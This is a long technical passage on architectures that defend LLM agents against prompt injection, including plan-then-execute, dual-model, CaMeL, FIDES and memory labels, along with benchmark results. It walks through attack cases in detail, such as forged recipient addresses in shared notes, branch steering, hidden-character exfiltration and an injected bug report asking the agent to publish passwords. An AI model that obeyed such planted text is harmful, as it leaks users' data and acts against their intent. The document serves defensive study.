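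Filters on new memories have the same difficulty as other filters. The 2026 study that cites MINJA tested defenses in agents that work with health records, including trust scores for each entry. A threshold that was too strict rejected every entry, while one that was too loose let subtle attacks through. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defenses applied when the agent saves an entry were much weaker against attacks that went beyond directly corrupting a single entry. In harder cases, the harm came from several entries in combination, or from an entry that stayed dormant until a certain context appeared. A filter that examines one new entry at a time is unlikely to recognize either.

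A stricter design saves nothing automatically while outside content is in the context window. The user can still save a note, but the orchestrator first shows her the exact text. This makes the agent less convenient and probably less capable. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more freely improved agents' performance on long tasks and also gave attackers more opportunities.

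Each entry should also record the content that was in the context window when the agent saved it. If a web page later turns out to be malicious, the operator can find and delete every memory it may have influenced. Without that record, the operator may have to erase all of the user's saved memories to be sure of removing the affected ones.

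## An email and calendar assistant that separates planning from untrusted text

In the EchoLeak case, Copilot only answered questions. An assistant that can also send email and edit the calendar gives an attacker more ways to do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze one that has the same access as its user. She might ask it for a project's current status, have it tell her regular collaborators that she is on vacation next week, or have it reply to an email with the information the sender wants. She has no reason to attack the assistant, since it can do only what she can do herself. The danger comes from outsiders, who can send her emails, attachments and calendar invitations. They may want to steal data, delete a message before she reads it, or ask a coworker in her name to approve something.

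Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action after an agent has read it. They describe several patterns that apply this principle. Four of them either settle the agent's decisions before the text arrives or keep the text away from the model that makes those decisions.

### Plan-then-execute

Suppose the user writes, "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe." In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model sees this request and the list of tools, and writes a plan before the orchestrator fetches any data:

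1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body left blank for now.

The orchestrator then runs only these two steps. After step 1, the model reads the calendar and writes the body. If an outsider's invitation contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the model may try to follow it, but the orchestrator won't forward the inbox because the plan has no such step. Untrusted text therefore cannot change which actions run or in what order, a property called control-flow integrity.

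The invitation can still change the email's content. It could make the model omit a meeting or write that the user supports a certain payment, and her boss would receive this from her real address. The recipient is protected only because the model chose the address before reading the calendar. If the plan had required the model to find the address in an old email, an attacker could have changed that too.

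A plan that fixes the tools but leaves their arguments open may therefore protect very little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan allows only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The pattern has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on data. For the vacation notice, neither the number of emails nor their recipients are known when the planner writes the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a flexible enough plan could handle this, and that an email assistant's choice of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text.

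The orchestrator has to enforce the plan, because models often depart from plans even when nobody is attacking them. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents that wrote a plan and then acted step by step kept its structure in only 22–45% of runs. Enforcing the structure in code raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, but only from 0.36 to 0.44 on a set of software bugs. Debugging probably gains less because each step depends more on what the previous step revealed.

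### Map-reduce

With a fixed plan, one model may read all the calendar entries together, so a malicious entry can affect how the model describes the others. The map-reduce pattern gives each item its own model call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. The orchestrator sends each file to a separate call that has no tools and may answer only yes or no. It collects the files marked "yes," and a final call writes the email.

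A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by sending an invoice. The file cannot affect the other files or determine the recipient. This protection fails if the final model call reads the files to summarize them, so the orchestrator should attach them without showing the model their contents.

Isolated calls cannot compare documents. If one email places an order and a later one cancels it, the call that reads the first email will treat the order as current. The pattern also needs a separate call for every item, so a large inbox requires many calls. Yes-or-no answers are of little use to someone who wants to know how a project is going.

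The orchestrator can combine the answers in a way that limits the influence of any single item. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent that turns each product review into scores from 0 to 10 and takes the median. Suppose nine honest reviews score 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. A fake review scoring 10 raises the mean from 3.4 to 4.1 but the median only from 3 to 3.5. Ten fake reviews would raise the median to 10, so the shop still has to limit who can post reviews.

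### The dual-model pattern

Map-reduce is a special case of a more general design from April 2023. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller and which corresponds to the orchestrator here, passes variables between them. The assistant would send the schedule like this:

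1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks for today's calendar. The orchestrator fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a formatted version of $VAR1. The orchestrator gives the actual calendar to the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks to send $VAR2 to John Doe's address.
4. The orchestrator replaces $VAR2 with the text and sends the email.

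The privileged model receives the names of the variables but never their contents. It can therefore choose each step as it goes instead of planning them all in advance, and instructions injected into an invitation cannot influence its choices.

But the attacker can still control the contents of $VAR2. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the quarantined model could hide private details in the email using invisible characters. The model could also include a new injection aimed at the boss's assistant. That assistant would receive the text from a colleague's address, so a label based on the sender would mark it as internal.

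Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model extracts both. An injection planted in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead. Because the address is hidden in a variable, the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the change.

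The pattern makes tasks harder when the privileged model must react to the contents of a message. For example, the assistant needs to know what information a sender requested before it can reply with it. The quarantined model could write a search query and store it as a variable, but the sender would then control what the assistant looks up in the user's inbox, so a stranger could ask for the salary list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss of usefulness because the assistant should not take new instructions from untrusted data, but their own example of a reply seems to be an exception.

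Willison called his solution "pretty bad." It makes the application more complicated, and a developer could undo all the protection by later adding a feature that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model. An attacker can also trick users into leaking data themselves. For example, the attacker could use an injected summary to get a user to paste scrambled text into a website to see a funny picture, when the text contains her private email.

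The separation may help privacy, though. Extracting and formatting text is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could run on the user's computer. The supplier of the larger model would then receive her request but not her calendar.

### Code-then-execute

In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the entire task as a program before the orchestrator reads any untrusted data:

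```python
entries = calendar.read(today)
schedule = quarantined_model("Format as a schedule", entries)
email.send(to="john.doe@company.com", body=schedule)
```

A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can express the vacation notice as "for each regular collaborator, send this email." An injected invitation can still change the text of the schedule, but the software that runs the program can record that the text came from the calendar and apply a rule before sending it, as CaMeL does.

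Conditions also give an attacker something new to exploit. Suppose the user asks the assistant to release the meeting room if the client has cancelled, so the program includes a branch for cancellation. Anyone who can edit the invitation can then mark the meeting as cancelled, and the assistant will release the room while following the program exactly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

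One study examined agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare in advance for cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, where agents use ordinary tools. About half the steps never ran. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of desktop tasks.

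In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built 101 tasks to measure the problem. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a dual-model agent, so fixing the plan in advance hardly helped. Their system, COBRA, has the planner attach limits to each branch beforehand, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Software then checks every outgoing request against those limits. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, which completed 97% as many tasks as the dual-model agent when there was no attack.

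The 97% is relative to a design that already completes fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent. The test counts an attack as successful only if the action breaks one of the active limits, so a false cancellation that leads to a permitted action would not count, although the user would still lose her room.

### NCC Group's three patterns

David Brauchler of NCC Group reaches similar designs in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, which describes three patterns. The page's date of January 2020 must be wrong, because the page discusses prompt injection, a term from 2022.

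The **gatekeeper** pattern closely resembles the dual-model one. A user-facing model can call sensitive functions, and a data-facing model that can't call them reads the untrusted text. The two can be instances of the same model with different permissions. Ordinary code combines their outputs for the user. As with the action-selector, conversation history can undo the separation, so Brauchler has the code replace the data-facing model's output with a placeholder before sending the history back to the user-facing model.

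An **orchestration tree** has a separate model for each task. A root model reads the user's request and chooses a "leaf" model, such as one that reads the weather or one that edits the account. Each leaf has only the functions for its own task, and the root never receives a leaf's output. Intermediate branches can read extra data to help route a request, but no data flows back up the tree. The root is the weak point because anyone who gets text into it can reach every leaf.

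The schedule request fits this tree badly because the email leaf needs the calendar leaf's output, which may contain an outsider's invitation. Brauchler advises against passing data between leaves unless the receiving leaf can trust everything the sending leaf read. The orchestrator could instead insert the schedule directly into the email, as with $VAR2, so that the email leaf never reads it.

In a **state machine**, the application moves between states that each have a few functions. An email assistant might have one state for reading and another for sending. Brauchler offers two ways to stop an injected email from moving the assistant into the sending state and acting there. The application can let only the user's own messages change the state. Or it can let other text change the state, but start the sending state without the earlier output and wait for new input from the user. A third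 option is to build each state as its own orchestration tree.

State machines suit products with predictable requests, such as IT support. They become hard to debug as they grow, and users who cannot see the states may get stuck in one that lacks the function they need.

Brauchler writes that these patterns have reduced risk in real deployments and that state machines have succeeded in mature applications. He names no product and gives no measurements, so an outsider cannot tell how often they worked or how much they reduced the applications' usefulness.

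### Numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed lists

Sometimes the trusted model needs information from the untrusted text. Brauchler's rule requires ordinary code to first convert the untrusted model's output into a safe type: a number, a yes-or-no answer or an item from a fixed list. The code rejects anything else. Another model should not do this check, because an attacker could use prompt injection against it too.

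Brauchler's Black Hat security conference talk, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, gives the example of a user who wants a raincoat. An untrusted model reads the reviews and recommends a coat, and the trusted model receives only the product's ID. When the user decides to buy the coat, the application asks her to confirm the purchase.

Jacob and colleagues applied the same idea to an assistant that arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of time slots from a fixed set. The privileged model compares these slots with the user's calendar and either proposes other times or books the meeting. The researchers simulated 100 pairs of people, with one person in each pair trying to extract the other's private calendar entries. No attack succeeded against this design.

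It is possible to calculate how little an attacker can communicate this way. The simulated calendars had nine one-hour slots a day for seven days, or 63 in all. If the list may contain three slots, the number of different messages is:

63³ = 250,047, or about 18 bits

That is less information than four random letters of the alphabet. A long list could encode a whole sentence, so Jacob and colleagues limit its length.

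The conversion removes instructions, but the value can still be false, and Jacob and colleagues exclude false inputs from their security claims. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a certain store. The agent looks up the price online and finds an inflated one on a planted page. The price is a valid number and Joe is the right recipient, so a check on either would let the payment through.

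The email assistant has the same problem if it identifies "regular collaborators" by counting recent emails and invitations. An outsider can send enough of both to get on the list and learn when the user will be away, even though the count is an integer computed without a language model. A count of only the emails the user sent and the meetings she accepted would be much harder to manipulate.

A fixed list is only as safe as its most harmful item. Brauchler says a list may include suggested function calls. If an email assistant's list contains "archive," "reply" and "delete," a malicious email can make the untrusted model choose "delete." The code will accept that choice, so the attacker can select the assistant's action unless the user has to confirm it.

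A developer can check more than a value's type, such as by capping a purchase quantity or requiring approval for payments above a certain amount. Xiang and colleagues suggest also checking where on a page a value came from. To find a company's quarterly revenue, for example, the agent would accept a number only from the revenue cell of the right table. This stops an attacker who can post a comment on the page, but not one who can edit the table.

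Even when every value is correct, someone who keeps proposing meeting times can learn from the replies which hours are free, whatever data types the assistant uses.

### Whether general-purpose agents can be secure

All these patterns prevent an agent from doing some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defenses rely on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

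Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argue that many useful tasks cannot follow a fixed plan. Suppose an agent must chart last week's sales, but the billing service has moved its data to a new address. An agent following a strict plan will keep calling the old address. The planner could include a branch for this failure, but it cannot foresee every failure, and in debugging each test result determines what to do next. Untrusted text may also contain instructions that the agent needs. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a message asking for a confirmation code that was sent to the user's inbox. The agent must follow that instruction to finish the task.

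Xiang and colleagues would therefore let the agent revise its plan and have a model approve each change. That model would see a structured description of the change, such as the old and new addresses, but never the raw web page or email. This breaks Brauchler's rule against using one model to check another, and an attacker might still supply the new address. Xiang and colleagues concede that their approach can't provide a perfect formal guarantee. They aim to stop easy attacks and make the rest difficult. The two groups therefore largely agree about what current models can guarantee, but disagree about how many tasks an agent should give up to get a guarantee.

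For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks about shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require replanning, so a defense can do well there by keeping the agent to its first plan. The table shows their results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

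| Defense | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No restriction | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 2–8% | 0–4% |
| CaMeL | Writes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Sets permissions and updates them during the task | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks later departures from it | 30–37% | 1–3% |

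An agent that completes no tasks is secure but useless. But these tasks are deliberately difficult, and office work probably includes many that resemble the schedule request. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points in the tests by Ma and colleagues described earlier, compared with 27 to 47 points here. How much a restriction reduces task completion evidently depends a great deal on the tasks.

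Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which a real assistant could do when its plan fails. The models in the table are old, and the researchers say their attacks are relatively weak against newer ones. They report that the defenses also struggled with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A better planner should write more complete programs, but it still cannot plan around information the agent gets only by opening an email.

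*ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict only one step ahead. Before the agent sees the result of each action, it names the tools it expects to need next. The system compares the next call with that prediction and examines unexpected tools more closely, but doesn't automatically reject them, so the agent can adapt. But the agent bases each prediction on everything it has read so far, including any earlier injection, and an attack that uses an expected tool would match the prediction.

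A developer can use different designs for different requests. For the schedule and the vacation notice, the assistant can follow a program written in advance, with recipients from the company directory or the user's own sent mail. That design does not suit the reply to a stranger, because the stranger decides what the reply should contain. For that request, the assistant could search only the files the user selects, remove invisible characters from its draft, and let the user send it herself.

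## CaMeL and FIDES: checking where data came from before each tool call

The dual-model pattern keeps an attacker's text away from the planning model, but that text can still reach the arguments of its tool calls. A forged address in Bob's meeting notes, for example, could still redirect a document. Two systems address this by recording where each value came from and who may read it. Before a tool runs, ordinary software checks those records against a policy. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2025) describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, May 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES. Both systems use information-flow control, which restricts where data may go and what it may influence, regardless of how the data is worded.

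### CaMeL's program, interpreter and policies

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning," follows the code-then-execute pattern, in which a privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone and a quarantined model handles untrusted text. According to Willison, CaMeL adds to this pattern by requiring the program to be in a restricted version of Python and each answer from the quarantined model to fit a type named in the program, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program, and a policy for each tool determines whether the interpreter may call it.

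Ordinary Python doesn't record which variables a value came from, so CaMeL uses its own interpreter, which runs the program step by step and tracks this. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the interpreter gives the address the same origin as the email. It stores this information in tags called capabilities, which list a value's sources and the people who may receive it.

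A policy can be short. In Willison's example, the program may always read the latest email but may send email only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

### Bob's document, step by step

Suppose a contractor attended the meeting with the user and Bob. All three can edit the notes, and the contractor has replaced Bob's address with his own. The document Bob requested is on the company drive, where only the user and Bob may open it. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program like this:

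```python
notes = get_latest_meeting_notes()
name = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes, type=str)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes, type=Email)
document = drive.fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

As it runs the first four lines, the interpreter labels each value:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
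| `notes` | The notes file, which the contractor can edit | User, Bob, contractor |
| `name` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, contractor |
| `address` | The notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, contractor |
| `document` | The company drive, but the notes file determined which document | User, Bob |

These four lines only read data, so the policies let them run. At `send_email`, the interpreter checks the recipient. The address came from a file that the contractor can edit, and it doesn't match any address the user already trusts, so the interpreter pauses and prompts her for approval. She sees the contractor's address and can refuse. A second rule, that every recipient must be allowed to read the attachment, would also catch the forgery. If the notes had contained Bob's real address and he was a known contact, the interpreter would have sent the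 email without prompting her.

The contractor could instead leave the address alone and change the document's name to "salary budget." The recipient check would then pass, because the address is Bob's. The rule about readers would stop the email if Bob is not allowed to open the salary budget. If he is allowed, the labels would not prevent him from receiving the wrong file.

The rule about readers also affects legitimate requests. People often email a document because the recipient can't open it yet. If only the user may read the document, sending it to Bob breaks the rule, so she has to approve the email.

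### Labels in FIDES

FIDES gives every value two labels. The integrity label records who could have influenced the value, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. In the simplest version, a value is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. In a more detailed version, each label is a set of people. *W* contains everyone who could have written to the value, and *R* contains everyone who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result gets this label:

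(*W*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*W*₂, *R*₂) = (*W*₁ ∪ *W*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read and edit one report, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read and edit another. All four could have influenced a summary of both reports, but only Ben and Cara may read it, because only they may read both reports. A result is therefore no more trusted than its least trusted input and no less secret than its most secret input.

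This rule becomes restrictive with language models because it is hard to tell which parts of the context window affected an answer. FIDES therefore assumes that all of them did. If an outsider's email enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every value carries every label and the labels can no longer be used to tell values apart.

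### Hidden variables

FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context window. CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time. Each time a tool returns data, the surrounding software does the following:

1. It compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation so far.
2. If adding the field would not make the conversation less trusted or more secret, it shows the planner the text.
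3. Otherwise it stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

For an email, the planner might receive the date, which the mail system supplied, and a variable name in place of the body. The conversation remains trusted, so the planner can still use powerful tools. As in the dual-model pattern, it can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents, or have an isolated model process them. If the task requires the planner to read the email itself, it can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the software blocks many later calls.

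Some decisions need only a little information from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check her last three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The isolated model returns yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. FIDES can include the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer, which carries one bit, and reject an untrusted sentence. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. An outsider can create a false meeting this way, but could do the same by sending an ordinary meeting request.

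However, the combining rule gives twenty yes-or-no answers the same type label as one, even though together they can carry 2²⁰ (about a million) different messages. The planner chooses the questions, which limits what an attacker can do with them, but a cautious policy would still cap the number of questions.

### FIDES policies and the forged address

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. Under the integrity rule, a tool that can do harm runs only if the decision to call it and all its arguments are trusted. Under the confidentiality rule, a tool may send a value only if every recipient is in the value's set *R* of permitted readers. Developers can require either rule or both, and relax them for particular arguments. For example, they can require a trusted recipient but allow the message to draw on a web search.

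These choices determine whether the email is sent to the forged address. If the recipient has to be trusted, FIDES blocks the email because the address came from the notes. Costa and colleagues tested looser policies. Their integrity rule checked only whether the decision to call the tool was trusted and ignored the labels of the arguments. An email needed to pass only one of the two rules. Since the notes would be in a hidden variable, the decision to send the document would count as trusted, and the contractor would apparently receive it.

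Costa and colleagues justify the looser policy by assuming that a disclosure decided in a trusted context is intentional. Here the user did intend to disclose the document, but to Bob. Developers who use FIDES for email should therefore apply the stricter rule to recipients.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most published measurements of these systems come from AgentDojo, which simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask for a summary of her unread emails, one of which contains text an attacker planted to get her calendar sent to an outside server.

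The planted text appears where outsiders could realistically write, such as an email body or a file. After each run, ordinary software, not a language model, checks the simulated accounts to see whether an email went out or money moved.

AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real developer cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use, so these labels are more accurate than a company could expect its own to be. But they are also quite strict, because an attack in one email body makes every email body untrusted, including those from coworkers.

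### What FIDES costs in completed tasks

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, as given in the September 2025 version of the paper. The last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Model and agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, policies without hidden variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
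| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, undefended | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, policies without hidden variables | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize FIDES's advantage over a basic planner that enforces the same policies but has no hidden variables. FIDES completes 8% more tasks than this planner when both use GPT-4o and 16% more when both use o1, an early reasoning model. Compared with an undefended agent, FIDES completes about 34 percentage points fewer tasks with GPT-4o and 23 fewer with o1.

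FIDES did better with o1 because o1 handled variables more reliably than GPT-4o, which sometimes confused their names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the conversation's integrity. When FIDES ran on o1 with its policies switched off, it came within about 6 points of the undefended agent, so most of the remaining loss comes from the policies.

Many of the failures are therefore deliberate. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill or a letter and do what it says. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. The share is 5% for office tasks but more than 40% for banking and Slack. Li and colleagues count far fewer tasks that require replanning, probably because a program written in advance can handle many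 of these decisions with a conditional statement.

These tests used a fixed attack whose text names the agent's tools. It succeeded 152 times against the undefended GPT-4o agent, 21 times against FIDES without policies and never against FIDES with policies. Attacks also reduced the undefended agent's average completion of users' tasks from 84% to 72%, while FIDES stayed at about 50%.

The count of zero successful attacks on FIDES depends on a manual review. AgentDojo's software counted three, which Costa and colleagues rejected after reading the runs. Across all the agents they reviewed, some of the rejected cases were errors in which the benchmark counted a call that the policy had blocked. Others were real effects that the policies allow, such as an extra calendar event with no participants or an answer that praises a certain hotel. The attack therefore never caused a forbidden action,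 but the attacker still had some influence.

Costa and colleagues report no figures for time or tokens. Each question to the isolated model adds a turn, and their planner asks only one at a time. They suggest batching questions to reduce the delay. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the overhead of such methods as large enough to limit their use in agents that have to respond quickly.

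### An independent test of CaMeL

CaMeL's researchers wrote that their approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark." Ma and colleagues got much less favorable results in 2026 when they used CaMeL's own code and policies to run 57 banking, Slack and travel tasks on five models. They left out the office tasks, where the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in over half the cases. Their adaptive attacker had six rounds of revision, as in the filter tests described earlier.

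| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

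CaMeL stopped nearly every attack because its checks depend on where a value came from, so rewording the injection does little to help the attacker. The few attacks that succeeded were all in travel tasks. One travel attack only tries to make the agent recommend a hotel, which requires no forbidden tool call, so it may account for some or all of these successes.

The loss of usefulness varied widely between settings. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 11 of the 20 travel tasks, the same as the undefended agent, but only 5 of the 21 Slack tasks, compared with 20 for the undefended agent. This fits Costa and colleagues' classification, since Slack tasks depend on what the agent reads far more often than travel tasks do.

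A more capable model doesn't always lose less performance with CaMeL. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed the most tasks without a defense, but its completion rate also fell the most with CaMeL, by about 51 percentage points.

ROPE, a less complete defense that checks only where sensitive arguments came from, preserved more of the agent's usefulness. With ROPE, the agent completed 59.6% of tasks on GPT-4o-mini, and the defense let 4.4% of adaptive attacks through. Several members of Ma's team also built ROPE, so they have an interest in this comparison.

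For Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced attack success from 1.8% to 0.5% but lowered task completion by almost 30 percentage points. On those figures alone, it is a poor tradeoff. The argument for CaMeL is that the attacker had only six rounds, and tests by Kurakin and colleagues showed that a persistent attacker can achieve much more. A developer might accept the lower task completion for an agent that can transfer money, but probably should not for one that books meeting rooms.

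### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of a company's data that differ only in their secrets, and write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ to mean that their public parts are identical. Let *g* be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls. The property requires that:

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

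As long as the agent makes the same calls, changing a secret cannot change what an outsider sees. This holds however an attacker words the injection, provided the labels and policies are correct.

But the agent may make different calls depending on the secret. If it emails a lawyer only when a client has cancelled a contract, anyone who sees the email learns about the cancellation, even if the message is blank. If an observer can see which of eight tools the agent chooses, each step can reveal up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. To block these leaks, FIDES would have to forbid almost every outgoing call after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

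The guarantee does not ensure that the agent's text is true. If a prompt injection in an email causes the isolated model to write an empty or misleading summary, FIDES can label the summary as untrusted and still send it to the user's manager. A policy could require trusted text in every message, but then the assistant could no longer summarize email from outside.

Labels also do not catch the agent's own mistakes. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw a large payment, judged it suspicious from the amount and changed the password without reading its description. FIDES allowed the password change because the model had read only trusted fields.

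Even without labels, CaMeL's fixed program prevents text the agent reads later from adding lines to it. That text can still determine which branch the program takes, as in the false cancellation of the meeting room. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that CaMeL without policies still separates the two models but doesn't check data flow. Bob's document would then go to the forged address, as in the original dual-model pattern.

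### Writing labels and policies

Someone therefore has to write a policy for each tool, and CaMeL's guarantee depends on every policy being correct. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' benchmark, because CaMeL would have needed extensive new policies for each set of tasks. CaMeL's researchers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain these policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

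Strict policies also produce many approval requests, and people who see too many tend to accept them without reading them. In Bob's case, approval works only if the user notices that the address is wrong. She has a fair chance of noticing if the prompt shows the address, its source in the shared notes and the document's permitted readers, but not if it only asks whether to send the email.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and a malicious report contains instructions to read a file of passwords and publish the contents in a comment. The software lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private. Because the comment tool accepts only public data, the software blocks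 the comment or asks a person to decide.

This release treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label one source creates a gap without any warning. NCC Group sees the same weakness in designs that rely on developers remembering every check. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. That default would be safer, but it would break more agents until developers had labeled all the tools those agents use.

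Microsoft also lists overly cautious labels and coarse approval requests among the release's limits. If a developer turns off the automatic hiding of untrusted text, a single outside report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that report from the context.

Researchers have proposed several ways to relax labels safely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a verified digital signature could justify more trust, for example in a supplier's official documentation. It also considers labels that estimate how much each input influenced an output. Such labels would cause fewer needless blocks, but the agent's security would depend on the accuracy of the estimates. Costa and colleagues mention relabelling a document as trusted once it passes an injection filter. An attacker who gets past the filter would also get past the labels, so this option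 loses much of the advantage that labels have over filtering.

### Designs from 2026

Some newer designs let agents do more after reading untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* gives tools to a sub-agent that reads such text, which the dual-model pattern forbids. Once the sub-agent reads a page from an unknown site, its label changes and the software blocks any write that requires the user's own level of trust. The sub-agent can still use tools that do not require that level. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced sensitive arguments, and NeuroTaint, which tracks influence through both the model and the surrounding code.

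*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends labels to agents that remember earlier requests. In its example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday and saves its details, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. If the saved text enters Tuesday's context window without its label, the agent could still send the payment to the attacker.

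SPA stores each saved value with its original labels. When the user makes a new request, the planner sees only a description of the saved item, such as "Acme invoice," and writes a complete plan. Before any tool runs, software checks the labels through the whole plan, including the labels on values that determine which branch the plan takes. The account number would still be untrusted on Tuesday, so a policy that requires a trusted payee would reject the payment.

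If the check fails, SPA ends the request without giving the planner a reason. FIDES reports a blocked call to the planner, which can then try something else. Girrens and Wang want to prevent a planner from revising an unsafe plan until one version passes. But a legitimate plan with a small flaw also fails.

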